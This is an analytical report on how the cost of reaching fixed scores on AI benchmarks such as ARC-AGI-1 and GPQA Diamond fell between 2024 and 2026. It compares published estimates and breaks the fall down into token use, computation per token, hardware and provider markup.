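As on ARC-AGI-1, the largest falls in cost are measured from the first systems to reach a high score. Those systems tend to cost a lot to run because they run a model many times or use a company's most expensive version. Someone who needed 54% in early December 2025 had no cheaper choice, so their cost did fall 760-fold, but the fall was much smaller for anyone who needed only a third of the puzzles solved.

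Google's Deep Think mode scored higher while also becoming cheaper. Vahdati and colleagues list it at 45.1% for $77.16 per task in 2025 and at 84.6% for $13.62 per task by February 2026. These costs may be less reliable than the others, since ARC Prize bases some provisional estimates on the price of Gemini 3 Pro.

In December 2025, Poetiq reported a score of 75% for under $8 per task with GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). This result isn't comparable with the scores in the tables above, because Poetiq used the public tasks and those scores come from the semi-private set. Poetiq also said that the extra-high effort setting was probably cheaper than high, because the model reached correct answers sooner.

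ARC Prize's average human participant scored 60% at a cost of $17 per solved task. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly lower and cost slightly less. By the end of July 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% for about 1/400 of the human cost. Even at a wage of $20 an hour, a person would have cost nearly 20 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### Prices after July 2026

OpenAI also has a low-cost model that scores very close to DeepSeek V4 Flash on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize lists that model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at 90.7% and 59.6% respectively, in a result dated one day before the two-cent one. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on July 31, which would have reduced its cost per task to a fifth of what it was.

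DeepSeek's model still cost about 60% less per task than Luna on Artificial Analysis' index. A key reason was DeepSeek's 98% discount on input that its servers have recently processed, compared with the usual 90%. That discount should matter much less on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, where the input is short and most of the bill is for reasoning, so the gap on ARC could be quite different.

Many models released in the autumn of 2026 scored in the same range or higher. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark Open both reached 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 in October, and Inception's Mercury 3 Preview reached 88.5%. ARC Prize's list of results gives their scores but not their costs, so it doesn't show whether any of them cost less than two cents per task.

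A rough estimate is possible for DeepSeek's next model. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but it costs more per token. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* gives $1.20 per million output tokens, more than four times the price of V4 Flash. If the new model also needs about 70,000 tokens per puzzle, it costs about 8 cents:

```
70,000 tokens × $1.20 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.084
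```

The assumption is uncertain. Both models wrote about 210 million tokens on Artificial Analysis' index, but the company changed the tests between the two runs. To stay at two cents per puzzle, V4.1 Flash would have to solve each one in about 17,000 tokens.

Vahdati and colleagues list a system by Land that also scored 94.5%, by combining models from three companies, for $11.40 per task. Even at about eight cents per task, the cost of that score would have dropped about 135-fold between early 2026 and October. DeepSeek's cheapest option may have become more expensive over the summer while scores above 90% became cheaper.

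### Saturation at 98.5%

By November 2026, ARC-AGI-1 could no longer separate the strongest models, because ten entries on ARC Prize's list were tied at the top score of 98.5%. The leading models probably all fail on the same one or two tasks, perhaps because those tasks are ambiguous. Two people who attempted the original private tasks did no better. Chollet and colleagues report that they scored 97% and 98%, though between them they solved every task.

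Models with equal scores at this level can still differ in ability. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 both score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, but Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2 and 35% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, while GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% and 100%. Comparing their costs on ARC-AGI-1 could show which model solves easy puzzles more cheaply, but it would show little about the cost of the reasoning that separates them on harder tests.

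The effort setting also distorts cost comparisons near the ceiling. Claude Opus 5 gained nothing on ARC-AGI-1 between high and max effort, so its cost at max effort overstates what its score requires. A fair comparison would use the lowest setting at which each model reaches the ceiling. It would still cover only a short period, because the earliest of the ten tied entries, Claude Fable 5, dates from June 2026. It couldn't extend back to the o3 preview in 2024, which scored well below 98.5%.

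Strong models also make it harder to compare costs at lower scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88% at low effort and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 84%, so neither model has a measured price at 75%. The two-cent figure is therefore an upper limit on what a 75% score cost by July 2026. Matched comparisons are still possible on ARC-AGI-2 at around 55%, since DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 46% at low effort and 56% at high, but ARC Prize would need to publish the cost at each setting.

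## Do other hard reasoning benchmarks show the same fall?

Costs have fallen on other hard benchmarks too, though usually more slowly than on ARC-AGI. Studies that track the full cost of answering a question at a fixed score mostly find that it falls 3-fold to 30-fold a year, compared with about 86-fold for a 75% score on ARC-AGI-1. Estimates based on token prices vary far more, from less than 2-fold to 900-fold a year. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers measured and which start date they used.

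### The 13-fold estimate

The broadest estimate comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year, since 2023. He tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. His main benchmark is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. The main score threshold on that test is 81.25%, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

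How fast costs fall depends on the subject. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the work, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that costs fell 16- to 19-fold per year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold per year in games such as chess.

In their best-known example, the cost fell much faster than any of these averages. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Roodman and Bye call the first model o3, but they probably mean o3-mini, which OpenAI released on the date they give. OpenAI didn't release o3 itself until April.

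```
13-fold a year for 18 months:   13 to the power of 1.5  = about 47-fold
The GPQA Diamond example:       $0.30 ÷ $0.0004         = 750-fold
```

Roodman and Bye give 725-fold, presumably from unrounded costs. Either figure works out at roughly 80-fold per year.

The fall in the example is so far above the average partly because costs fall fastest when a score is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold per year at first and 4.7-fold per year two years later. If the rate slowed evenly between those two points, the cost would fall about 140-fold in the first 18 months, only a fifth of the fall in the example.

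OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% at the end of July 2026, which could account for the rest. If the $0.0004 includes that cut, Luna originally cost about $0.002 a question, and the cost had fallen 150-fold before the cut.

At 13-fold per year, costs would have fallen about 60-fold in the 19 months between the o3 preview and DeepSeek V4 Flash. On ARC-AGI-1, they fell 1,300-fold at a score of about 75% and 225,000-fold at about 88%. The 1,300-fold fall is close to the pace that Roodman and Bye found for newly reached scores, but the 225,000-fold fall is much faster, even allowing for the uncertain cost of the preview.

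### Price per token and cost per question

In 2025, Epoch AI used a simpler measure, the price per million tokens. For each of six benchmarks, it tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match a well-known model's score. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold per year, depending on the score to be matched.

GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored 53% at 12 cents per million tokens. Those two prices imply a fall of about 27-fold per year. Epoch's published figure for matching GPT-4's score is 40-fold per year, because Epoch fitted a trend line through all the price drops in between, and the line starts above GPT-4's actual price and ends below Phi 4's. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the trend line for GPT-4's score falls only about 16-fold per year. Both comparisons start with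 GPT-4 at the same price, so the choice of benchmark alone more than doubles the rate.

The price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and answers a question in 500 tokens, so the answer costs half a cent. If a newer reasoning model costs $1 per million tokens but uses 20,000 tokens on the same question, its answer costs two cents, four times as much.

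*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this. The researchers multiplied the number of tokens each model used in Epoch's benchmark runs by the lowest token price available at the time, which they took from archived pages of Artificial Analysis. Their prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. The study covered GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the American mathematics contest AIME, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix problems in real software projects.

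For each benchmark, they fitted an equation of this form:

log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

Here logit(score) is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a step from 90% to 95% counts for about as much as one from 50% to 68%. The coefficient b measures how much more a higher score costs, and c measures how the cost of a given score changes over time. With time in years and natural logarithms, c = −1.67 means that costs fall by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

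Their main estimates use only models on the cost-score frontier at the time of their release.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, frontier models | 90% interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

The SWE-bench figure is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes 1, which would mean no fall. The other two benchmarks show a clear decline.

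Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rates are lower than Epoch's 2025 rates. They counted tokens, and reasoning models use many. They started in 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period. They also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Their AIME result is compatible with Epoch's later estimate for mathematics. The upper end of their GPQA Diamond interval is below 13-fold, but Roodman's data also cover 2023 and much of 2026.

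Counting the tokens used per task, as well as their price, can also make the fall look larger. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) describes Epoch's newer method as covering different reasoning settings and token budgets as well as different models. A strong new model can often match an old score with little reasoning, and the price per token doesn't reflect that saving.

Zhu, an economist at the Oxford Internet Institute, found a much slower decline across the whole market. He combined 21,024 posted prices with an estimate of each model's ability based on its benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the token price of a given level of ability fell by about 40% per year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

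This index averages all the models in Zhu's data, including many that a cost-conscious buyer would ignore, but that explains only part of the difference. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, the token price still fell just 1.6-fold per year at one level and 2.3-fold at a higher one. The data for these rates also start after the steep price drops of 2023 and 2024 that Epoch measured in its first study.

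The choice of benchmarks also affected his result. Six of the nine benchmarks he could check showed a pattern that leaked test questions might explain. Excluding those six reduced the estimated fall from 40% to about 29% per year, and the interval around that estimate included zero.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and could not establish any decline. He acknowledges that this result doesn't contradict the 13-fold estimate. He had only one set of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to every earlier month. Those counts covered 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier.

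### Cost per correct answer

A cost per question treats right and wrong answers alike. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, proposed a measure that accounts for failures. The cost-of-pass is the expected cost of getting one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that an attempt succeeds

If an attempt costs $0.10 and succeeds 25% of the time, the cost-of-pass is $0.10 ÷ 0.25 = $0.40, because the model needs four attempts on average. A model that costs $0.30 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time has a cost-of-pass of $0.33, so it is cheaper overall despite its higher price per attempt. The formula assumes the attempts are independent and leaves out the cost of checking which answer is correct, which could be substantial outside a benchmark.

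Applying the formula to a benchmark's average success rate can be misleading. A model that averages 50% might solve every problem half the time, or always solve half the problems and never solve the rest. In the second case, more attempts won't help with the unsolved problems, so their cost-of-pass is infinite. Erol and colleagues therefore calculated cost-of-pass for each problem separately and picked the cheapest option, which could be a model or a human expert. They assumed that the expert always answers correctly.

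A model that costs $0.10 per attempt might always solve one problem and never solve another. If an expert solves the second problem for $10, the average cost of a correct answer is ($0.10 + $10) ÷ 2 = $5.05, nearly all of it for the expert.

Using ten models, among others GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, Erol and colleagues tracked this average as new models came out. They fitted a curve that falls towards a floor:

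cost = a × e^(−bt) + c

The part above the floor, c, halves every ln(2) ÷ b months. Between May 2024 and February 2025, it halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and every 7.1 months on the 2024 AIME. Gundlach and colleagues convert these to yearly rates:

```
MATH-500:     2 to the power of (12 ÷ 2.6)  = 24.5-fold
AIME 2024:    2 to the power of (12 ÷ 7.1)  = 3.23-fold
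```

Both figures are extrapolated to a full year from about nine months of data. They also cover only the part of the cost above the floor, so the total cost would fall more slowly wherever the floor is above zero.

The expert's fee may explain why the cost of solving AIME problems appears to fall so much more slowly than in Gundlach's data. Erol and colleagues put the average cost per problem at $14.01 with GPT-4o as the only model available, and at $2.03 with o3-mini. An attempt by o3-mini probably cost only cents, so most of the $2.03 would be the expert's fee for problems the model couldn't solve. An average like this drops when a model solves new problems, but hardly changes when it becomes cheaper to solve the ones it already could.

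The fee also limits how high the starting cost can be. On ARC-AGI-1, a person cost far less than the o3 preview, so under Erol's rule a buyer would have chosen the person, and the starting cost would be the person's fee. With Vahdati and colleagues' estimate of the human cost, the total fall to DeepSeek V4 Flash would be roughly 15-fold to 30-fold, rather than 225,000-fold. The smaller figure better describes what someone with puzzles to solve would have saved, but it leaves out most of the change in the cost of running AI.

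### Which score, and starting when

| Study | What it tracks | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Cheapest token price at a fixed score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Erol and colleagues | Cost per correct answer, with expert fallback | May 2024 to February 2025 | 3.2-fold to 24.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 4.7-fold to 11.7-fold |
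| Zhu | Token price at a fixed ability, whole market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Roodman | Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |

The rate at which cost falls can differ widely with the target score, even within a single study. Gundlach and colleagues sorted models into bands by GPQA Diamond score and found that the cost of reaching the highest band fell 31-fold per year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. On ARC-AGI-1, the cost also fell much more at a score of 88% than at 61%.

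One reason is that the systems that set new records have become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold per year. The price of each new record therefore tends to start higher, so it has further to fall. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can also charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up.

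An annual rate can also be extrapolated from a shorter period. Epoch's 900-fold rate appears to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o cost $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024, and Phi 4 matched its score for 12 cents per million seven months later. The trend line falls about 53-fold over those months, and would fall nearly 900-fold only if it continued at the same rate for a full year.

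The 9-fold annual rate matches the fall in price for one level of performance on HumanEval, a programming test. Reaching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score cost $3.25 per million tokens in June 2023 and 12 cents in December 2024, a 27-fold fall in 18 months. Both series end with the same model at the same price on the same day, but they differ in starting point and length. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were all recent and might not last.

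Extrapolating from short periods is risky because prices fall in steps. Half of the total decline in Zhu's index came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered his data, and September 2025, when two small versions of GPT-5 did. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. On the mock AIME, Gundlach and colleagues noticed that a 10-cent budget could buy about the same score as a $1 budget had three months earlier. At their estimated rate of 11.7-fold a year, that drop would take nearly a year.

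In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, a fall of almost 7-fold within months. But Astra was expensive, at about 60% more per task than the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Measured from GPT-5.6 Sol, the cost fell to about a quarter (1.6 × 0.15 = 0.24), assuming that the company's tests and the effort settings are comparable. GPT-6.2 Sol also scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, so this comparison understates the fall at a fixed score.

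Artificial Analysis's data show a faster decline over a full year than Roodman's average. In *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 article for CatalystNeuro, Benjamin Dichter used the company's measurements of cost per task. He found that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier, and that the decline was accelerating. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one score, so the result doesn't depend on a single benchmark.

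### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

There is much less evidence on the cost of the hardest tests. FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of difficult mathematics problems, many at research level. TechSpot reports that the cost of reaching a given score in Epoch's data changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A yearly rate of decline for FrontierMath would depend almost entirely on whether the period included that drop. A study that ended in early 2026 could have concluded that costs were barely falling on hard mathematics, while they fell severalfold on easier tests.

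Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions from many disciplines, has even less cost data, and none of these studies reports how fast its cost has fallen. Developers regularly publish scores on the test, but a score doesn't show how many tokens the model used or what they cost. Gundlach and colleagues urge evaluators to publish prices and resource use more widely, because without them it is hard to tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a more expensive run.

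## How much of the fall comes from hardware and prices?

Cheaper hardware explains very little of the fall on ARC-AGI-1. In the 19 months between the o3 preview and DeepSeek V4 Flash, chip performance per dollar rose perhaps 1.5- to 3-fold, while the cost of scoring about 88% fell roughly 225,000-fold. Nearly all of the fall comes from systems using far fewer tokens per task and companies charging far less for each token. The price of a token depends on the size of the model, the efficiency of the servers and the company's margin, and outsiders can rarely tell how much each contributes.

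### Four factors in the cost of a task

The cost of a task is a product of four factors:

cost per task = tokens per task × computation per token × hardware cost per unit of computation × markup

Tokens per task includes every attempt the system makes. Computation per token is the arithmetic done for each token, which depends mostly on how much of the model is active at once. Hardware cost covers chips, servers and electricity, including idle time. The markup is the provider's price divided by its hardware cost, so a markup below 1 means the provider sells at a loss.

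Suppose a model uses 50,000 tokens on a puzzle and performs 200 billion operations per token, for a total of 10 million billion operations. If a billion billion operations cost the provider $2, the provider spends two cents on the puzzle. If it charges customers twice its cost, the customer pays four cents.

When two systems reach the same score, the ratio of their costs is the product of the four separate ratios. The logarithms of the ratios therefore add up, which makes it possible to give each factor a share of the total. Here is an invented 100-fold fall:

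| Factor | Fall | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 5-fold | 0.70 | 35% |
| Computation per token | 5-fold | 0.70 | 35% |
| Hardware cost | 2-fold | 0.30 | 15% |
| Markup | 2-fold | 0.30 | 15% |
| Total | 100-fold | 2.00 | 100% |

Each cause's share of the fall, measured in dollars, would depend on the order of the changes. For a task that starts at $100, halving hardware costs saves $50 if it happens first but $1 if it happens last, when the task already costs $2.

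Of the four factors, only the first two are algorithmic, because better models and methods can lower them on the same chips and at the same markup.

The formula leaves out the cost of training. A developer can spend more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run, and the saving then looks like a pure gain in efficiency. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much computation in training cuts the computation needed to answer roughly 10-fold.

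### Savings that are hard to classify

Some common ways of serving models more cheaply are hard to assign to a single factor. Quantization, for example, stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, such as 4 rather than 16. The model performs as many operations as before, but each one needs less memory and circuitry. A researcher who counts operations will attribute the saving to cheaper hardware, while one who counts bit-operations, which multiply each operation by the number of bits it handles, will see less computation per token and call the saving algorithmic. Quantization also changes the model itself and can make it less accurate.

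Caching reduces computation by letting a server reuse its intermediate results when a new request starts with text it has already processed. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and data centres, says that reuse is extremely high when models work as agents but irrelevant in single-turn tests of fixed length, which ARC-AGI-1 resembles. Gundlach and colleagues found that cached tokens made up a significant part of the cost on SWE-bench Verified, but they had no historical cache prices and had to apply current ones to earlier dates.

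Batching means processing many customers' requests together. A chip has to load the model's parameters from memory to produce a token, and with batching it can load them once for the whole batch. The arithmetic per token stays the same, but the chip spends less time waiting for memory, so each unit of computation costs less. A provider with many customers can fill larger batches, so a model can become cheaper to serve just by becoming more popular.

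Speculative decoding uses a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. Measured by operations, this is usually less efficient, because the large model rejects some of the drafted tokens. It still saves money when the chip would otherwise be waiting for data from memory.

Batching and speculative decoding fit best under hardware cost, but chip price indices don't capture them. Any estimate that subtracts chip improvements from a fall in prices will therefore leave these savings in the remainder, along with the savings from better algorithms.

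### How fast hardware gets cheaper

The usual estimate is that hardware performance per dollar improves by about 30% each year (Rahman, 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, Epoch AI). To make prices comparable, Epoch AI divided the cost of a complete eight-chip server at each chip's release by eight and adjusted for inflation.

A newer estimate from Epoch AI is higher. Across all AI chips sold each quarter from 2023 to 2025, weighted by spending, performance per dollar rose by 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. It grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

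The fall on ARC-AGI-1 began in December 2024, during the fast phase. Over its 1.61 years, the different rates add up as follows:

| Yearly gain in performance per dollar | Gain over 1.61 years |
|---|---|
| 30%, Rahman's rate | 1.5-fold |
| 49%, average for 2023 to 2025 | 1.9-fold |
| 91%, 2024 to 2025 | 2.8-fold |

The last row assumes that the pace of 2025 continued into 2026. It probably overstates the gain for a typical provider, because companies keep using their older chips. Many providers also rent chips, and rents can move differently from purchase prices.

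All these rates rely on peak performance from specification sheets, which may poorly predict how many tokens a chip can produce. According to a November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Faster memory, better connections between chips and better serving software could have contributed. If puzzle-solving gained as much, hardware and serving together would have cut costs about 5-fold over the 19 months, which would be only 13% of the ARC-AGI-1 fall on a logarithmic scale.

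Part of the hardware cost is the chip designer's markup. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e chip offered almost six times as much peak performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100. Some of that gap arises because Epoch AI priced Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including Nvidia's margin, but priced TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. A company that designs its own chips avoids the margin that its competitors pay, so how much of the hardware cost is markup depends on who owns the design.

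### An estimate of the algorithmic part

Gundlach and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the fall on GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME came from algorithms. They started from the yearly falls they had measured among models on the cost-score frontier.

They then repeated the calculation using only open-weight models. Any company with enough chips can serve these models, so a provider that charges much more than its costs should lose customers to a cheaper one. Falling prices for these models should therefore reflect lower costs more than shrinking margins. Finally, they divided the result by the yearly improvement in hardware.

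| Step | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models of all kinds | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight frontier models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| After dividing by hardware gains | 3.22-fold | 3.28-fold |
| 90% interval for the final figure | 1.54 to 6.75 | 1.36 to 7.89 |

The estimate is about 3-fold a year on both benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, hardware accounts for about a quarter of the fall in cost for open-weight models, measured on a logarithmic scale. Changes in models, methods and serving account for the rest.

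The paper takes its hardware rate from Rahman's note but seems to misread it slightly. Gundlach and colleagues describe the rate as a 30% yearly drop in the cost of a given performance, and their published figures divide by 1.43. Rahman's title describes a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which would mean dividing by 1.3:

```
Cost falls by 30%:                     1 ÷ 0.7   = 1.43     4.60 ÷ 1.43 = 3.22
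Performance per dollar rises by 30%:               1.30     4.60 ÷ 1.30 = 3.54
Epoch AI's newer rate:                             1.49     4.60 ÷ 1.49 = 3.09
```

The choice hardly matters, because all three results are well inside the interval.

Restricting the sample to frontier models changes the estimate much more. Across all 72 open-weight data points for GPQA Diamond, the hardware-adjusted rate is 0.85-fold a year, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.70. That would mean no measurable progress, or even a slight rise in the computation needed for a given score. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers optimise many models for other goals, such as speed. The 3-fold rate therefore describes the best option for a buyer who cares only about cost and score, and is a poor guide to the average new model.

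The stated interval may also be too narrow. The GPQA Diamond figure is based on 35 data points, and the researchers counted each price change as a new point. One model can therefore appear several times, but their regression treats the points as independent. They also left out price increases, which they attribute to cheap providers dropping old models, and this could make the fall look faster.

Tadepalli, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, needed a rate of efficiency progress for a model of whether AI research could accelerate itself. He considers the 3.22-fold figure the only one of his four sources that measures the right quantity, but calls it "not an ideal estimate" because it covers only two benchmarks and relies on "a sliver of open models over a short time period". He gave it half the weight in his average and divided the other half among three estimates from training,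 which cover about a decade and use direct measures of computation instead of inferring it from prices.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight prices on GPQA Diamond | 3.2-fold | 1/2 |
| Computation to train language models | 2.7-fold | 1/6 |
| Computation to train image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 1/6 |
| Language-model gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 |

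His average is equivalent to about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Two of the training estimates are close to the figure from prices, but this is only weak support for it, because a method that makes training cheaper doesn't necessarily make answers cheaper.

Energy offers another check, since a provider's margin doesn't affect how much electricity a model uses. Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with *Intelligence per Watt* (2025), in which Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the energy efficiency of models that run on local devices. They cite a 3.1-fold gain from 2023 to 2025 with the hardware held constant, and call it similar to their own 3-fold rate. The two figures seem to cover different lengths of time. If the 3.1-fold gain took two years, it amounts to about 1.8-fold a year:

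```
3.1 to the power of (1 ÷ 2) = 1.76
```

Gundlach and colleagues also say in the same paper that the energy estimates are close to the 1.7-fold yearly fall they found for the weakest models, which fits this reading. On this reading, the energy evidence supports slower algorithmic progress than the price evidence does, though 1.8-fold is still inside the price-based interval. Chips are also becoming more energy-efficient, with efficiency doubling every two years according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*.

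### Competition and markups

Comparing open-weight models with all frontier models also gives a rough idea of how much competition affects prices. On the AIME, costs fell 11.7-fold a year across all frontier models but only 4.7-fold among open-weight ones, a 2.5-fold difference. Shrinking margins on closed models could explain this, although closed models may also have improved faster at mathematics. On GPQA Diamond, the difference is only about 1.2-fold. Gundlach and colleagues noticed a sudden price drop there among closed models scoring between 40% and 60%, but not among open-weight models. They suspect competition caused it.

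Open-weight prices aren't a perfect measure of cost either, because a provider may sell below cost to win customers. Gundlach and colleagues excluded models priced at zero because they thought those prices were promotional, but low prices above zero can be promotional too.

Markups are harder to study because companies seldom change the price of an existing model. Gundlach and colleagues found only one closed model in their data whose token prices changed after release. Companies usually lower prices by launching a new model, so the price, the model's size and its ability all change at once.

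### The o3 price cut

OpenAI's o3 is an exception. On June 10, 2025, OpenAI cut the model's price by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. A fivefold drop would take more than seven months at the average rate of decline Roodman found, 13-fold a year.

When OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, a post on its developer forum described it as the "same exact model—just cheaper" and credited improvements to the software that serves it (edwinarbus, 2025). Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, also ruled out quantization: "Not quantized. Weights are the same" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

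ARC Prize reran o3 after the 80% API price cut, compared the results with the original ones and "observed no difference in performance", according to Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT o3 API 80% price drop has no impact on performance*. A test on a few hundred puzzles could miss a small change, but it would probably have caught a switch to a much weaker model.

The cost of a benchmark score therefore fell fivefold, with no sign that the model had changed. In April 2025, o3 at medium effort had cost $2.52 per task on ARC-AGI-2. At the new price, the same tokens would cost about 50 cents.

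The unchanged score on the retest can't show whether OpenAI lowered its costs or its margin, although Digitpatrox took it as confirmation that the model had become cheaper to serve. OpenAI had a reason to accept a lower margin, since Google's Gemini had been much cheaper at similar performance, according to The Decoder. In the prices that Willison collected, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $10 per million output tokens for requests of up to 200,000 tokens, a quarter of o3's old price and slightly more than its new one. But Anthropic was still charging $75 per million for Claude Opus 4, so competition did not force every company to match Google.

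More efficient serving and a lower profit margin probably both contributed to the lower price. OpenAI made another 80% cut, to the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, on July 31, 2026. The "0731" in the name of DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 matches that date. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is also consistent with OpenAI responding to a cheap competitor.

### Splitting the fall on ARC-AGI-1

The simplest way to break down the 225,000-fold fall is to divide out the known factors one at a time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the high-compute run used 172 times as much compute as the low-compute run. At Rahman's rate, hardware accounts for a factor of about 1.5.

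```
Total fall                          $4,500 ÷ $0.02             = 225,000
Without the extra computation       225,000 ÷ 172              = about 1,310
Hardware gain over 1.61 years       1.3 to the power of 1.61   = about 1.53
Everything else                     1,310 ÷ 1.53               = about 860
```

Dividing by 172 is the same as starting from the low-compute run, which cost $26 per task, so the remaining 860-fold drop also applies at a score of about 75%. It covers changes in the number of tokens each system needed, model size, server efficiency and markup.

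Whether the 172-fold part counts as algorithmic progress depends on the target score. In 2024, the preview needed 1,024 attempts per puzzle to reach 88%. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 89% with far less computation, so the reduction counts as progress at that score. A score of 75% never required the extra attempts, so eliminating them doesn't count as progress at that level. Extra spending also made progress on other benchmarks look faster than it was. Gundlach and colleagues found that record scores rose 48% faster than cost-adjusted scores on GPQA Diamond, 12% faster on SWE-bench Verified and 14% faster on the AIME.

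Token counts make it possible to split the 860-fold remainder further. At $0.28 per million tokens, DeepSeek's two cents would buy about 71,000 tokens. The low-compute run used about 335,000 per task, or 4.7 times as many.

| Part of the fall | Size | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computation in the high-compute run | 172-fold | 42% |
| Fewer tokens than in the low-compute run | 4.7-fold | 13% |
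| Cheaper hardware | 1.5-fold | 3% |
| Computation per token, serving and markup | about 180-fold | 42% |

Fewer tokens account for just over half of the fall on this scale. DeepSeek's model uses fewer because it needs far fewer attempts than the preview did, not because its reasoning is shorter. Its 71,000 tokens per task exceed the 56,000 the preview used in a single attempt.

The token figures are the firmest part of the split because they don't depend on what OpenAI would have charged for the preview. From 57 million tokens per task to about 71,000 is an 800-fold reduction at any price. Rounding in the two-cent figure puts it somewhere between 640-fold and 1,060-fold. The remainder, by contrast, changes in proportion to the assumed price:

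| Price assumed for the preview, per million tokens | Total fall | Fall in token price | Remainder after extra computation and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 (o1-pro) | 1.7 million-fold | 2,100-fold | 6,500-fold |
| $80 (o3-pro) | 225,000-fold | 290-fold | 860-fold |
| $40 (o3 at launch) | 114,000-fold | 140-fold | 430-fold |
| $8 (o3 after its price cut) | 23,000-fold | 29-fold | 86-fold |

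The $80 price probably makes the remainder too large, because it may count the cost of the preview's many attempts twice. The $8 price is probably too low, because the released o3 was a smaller model. The remainder seems more likely than not to be between 86-fold and 860-fold.

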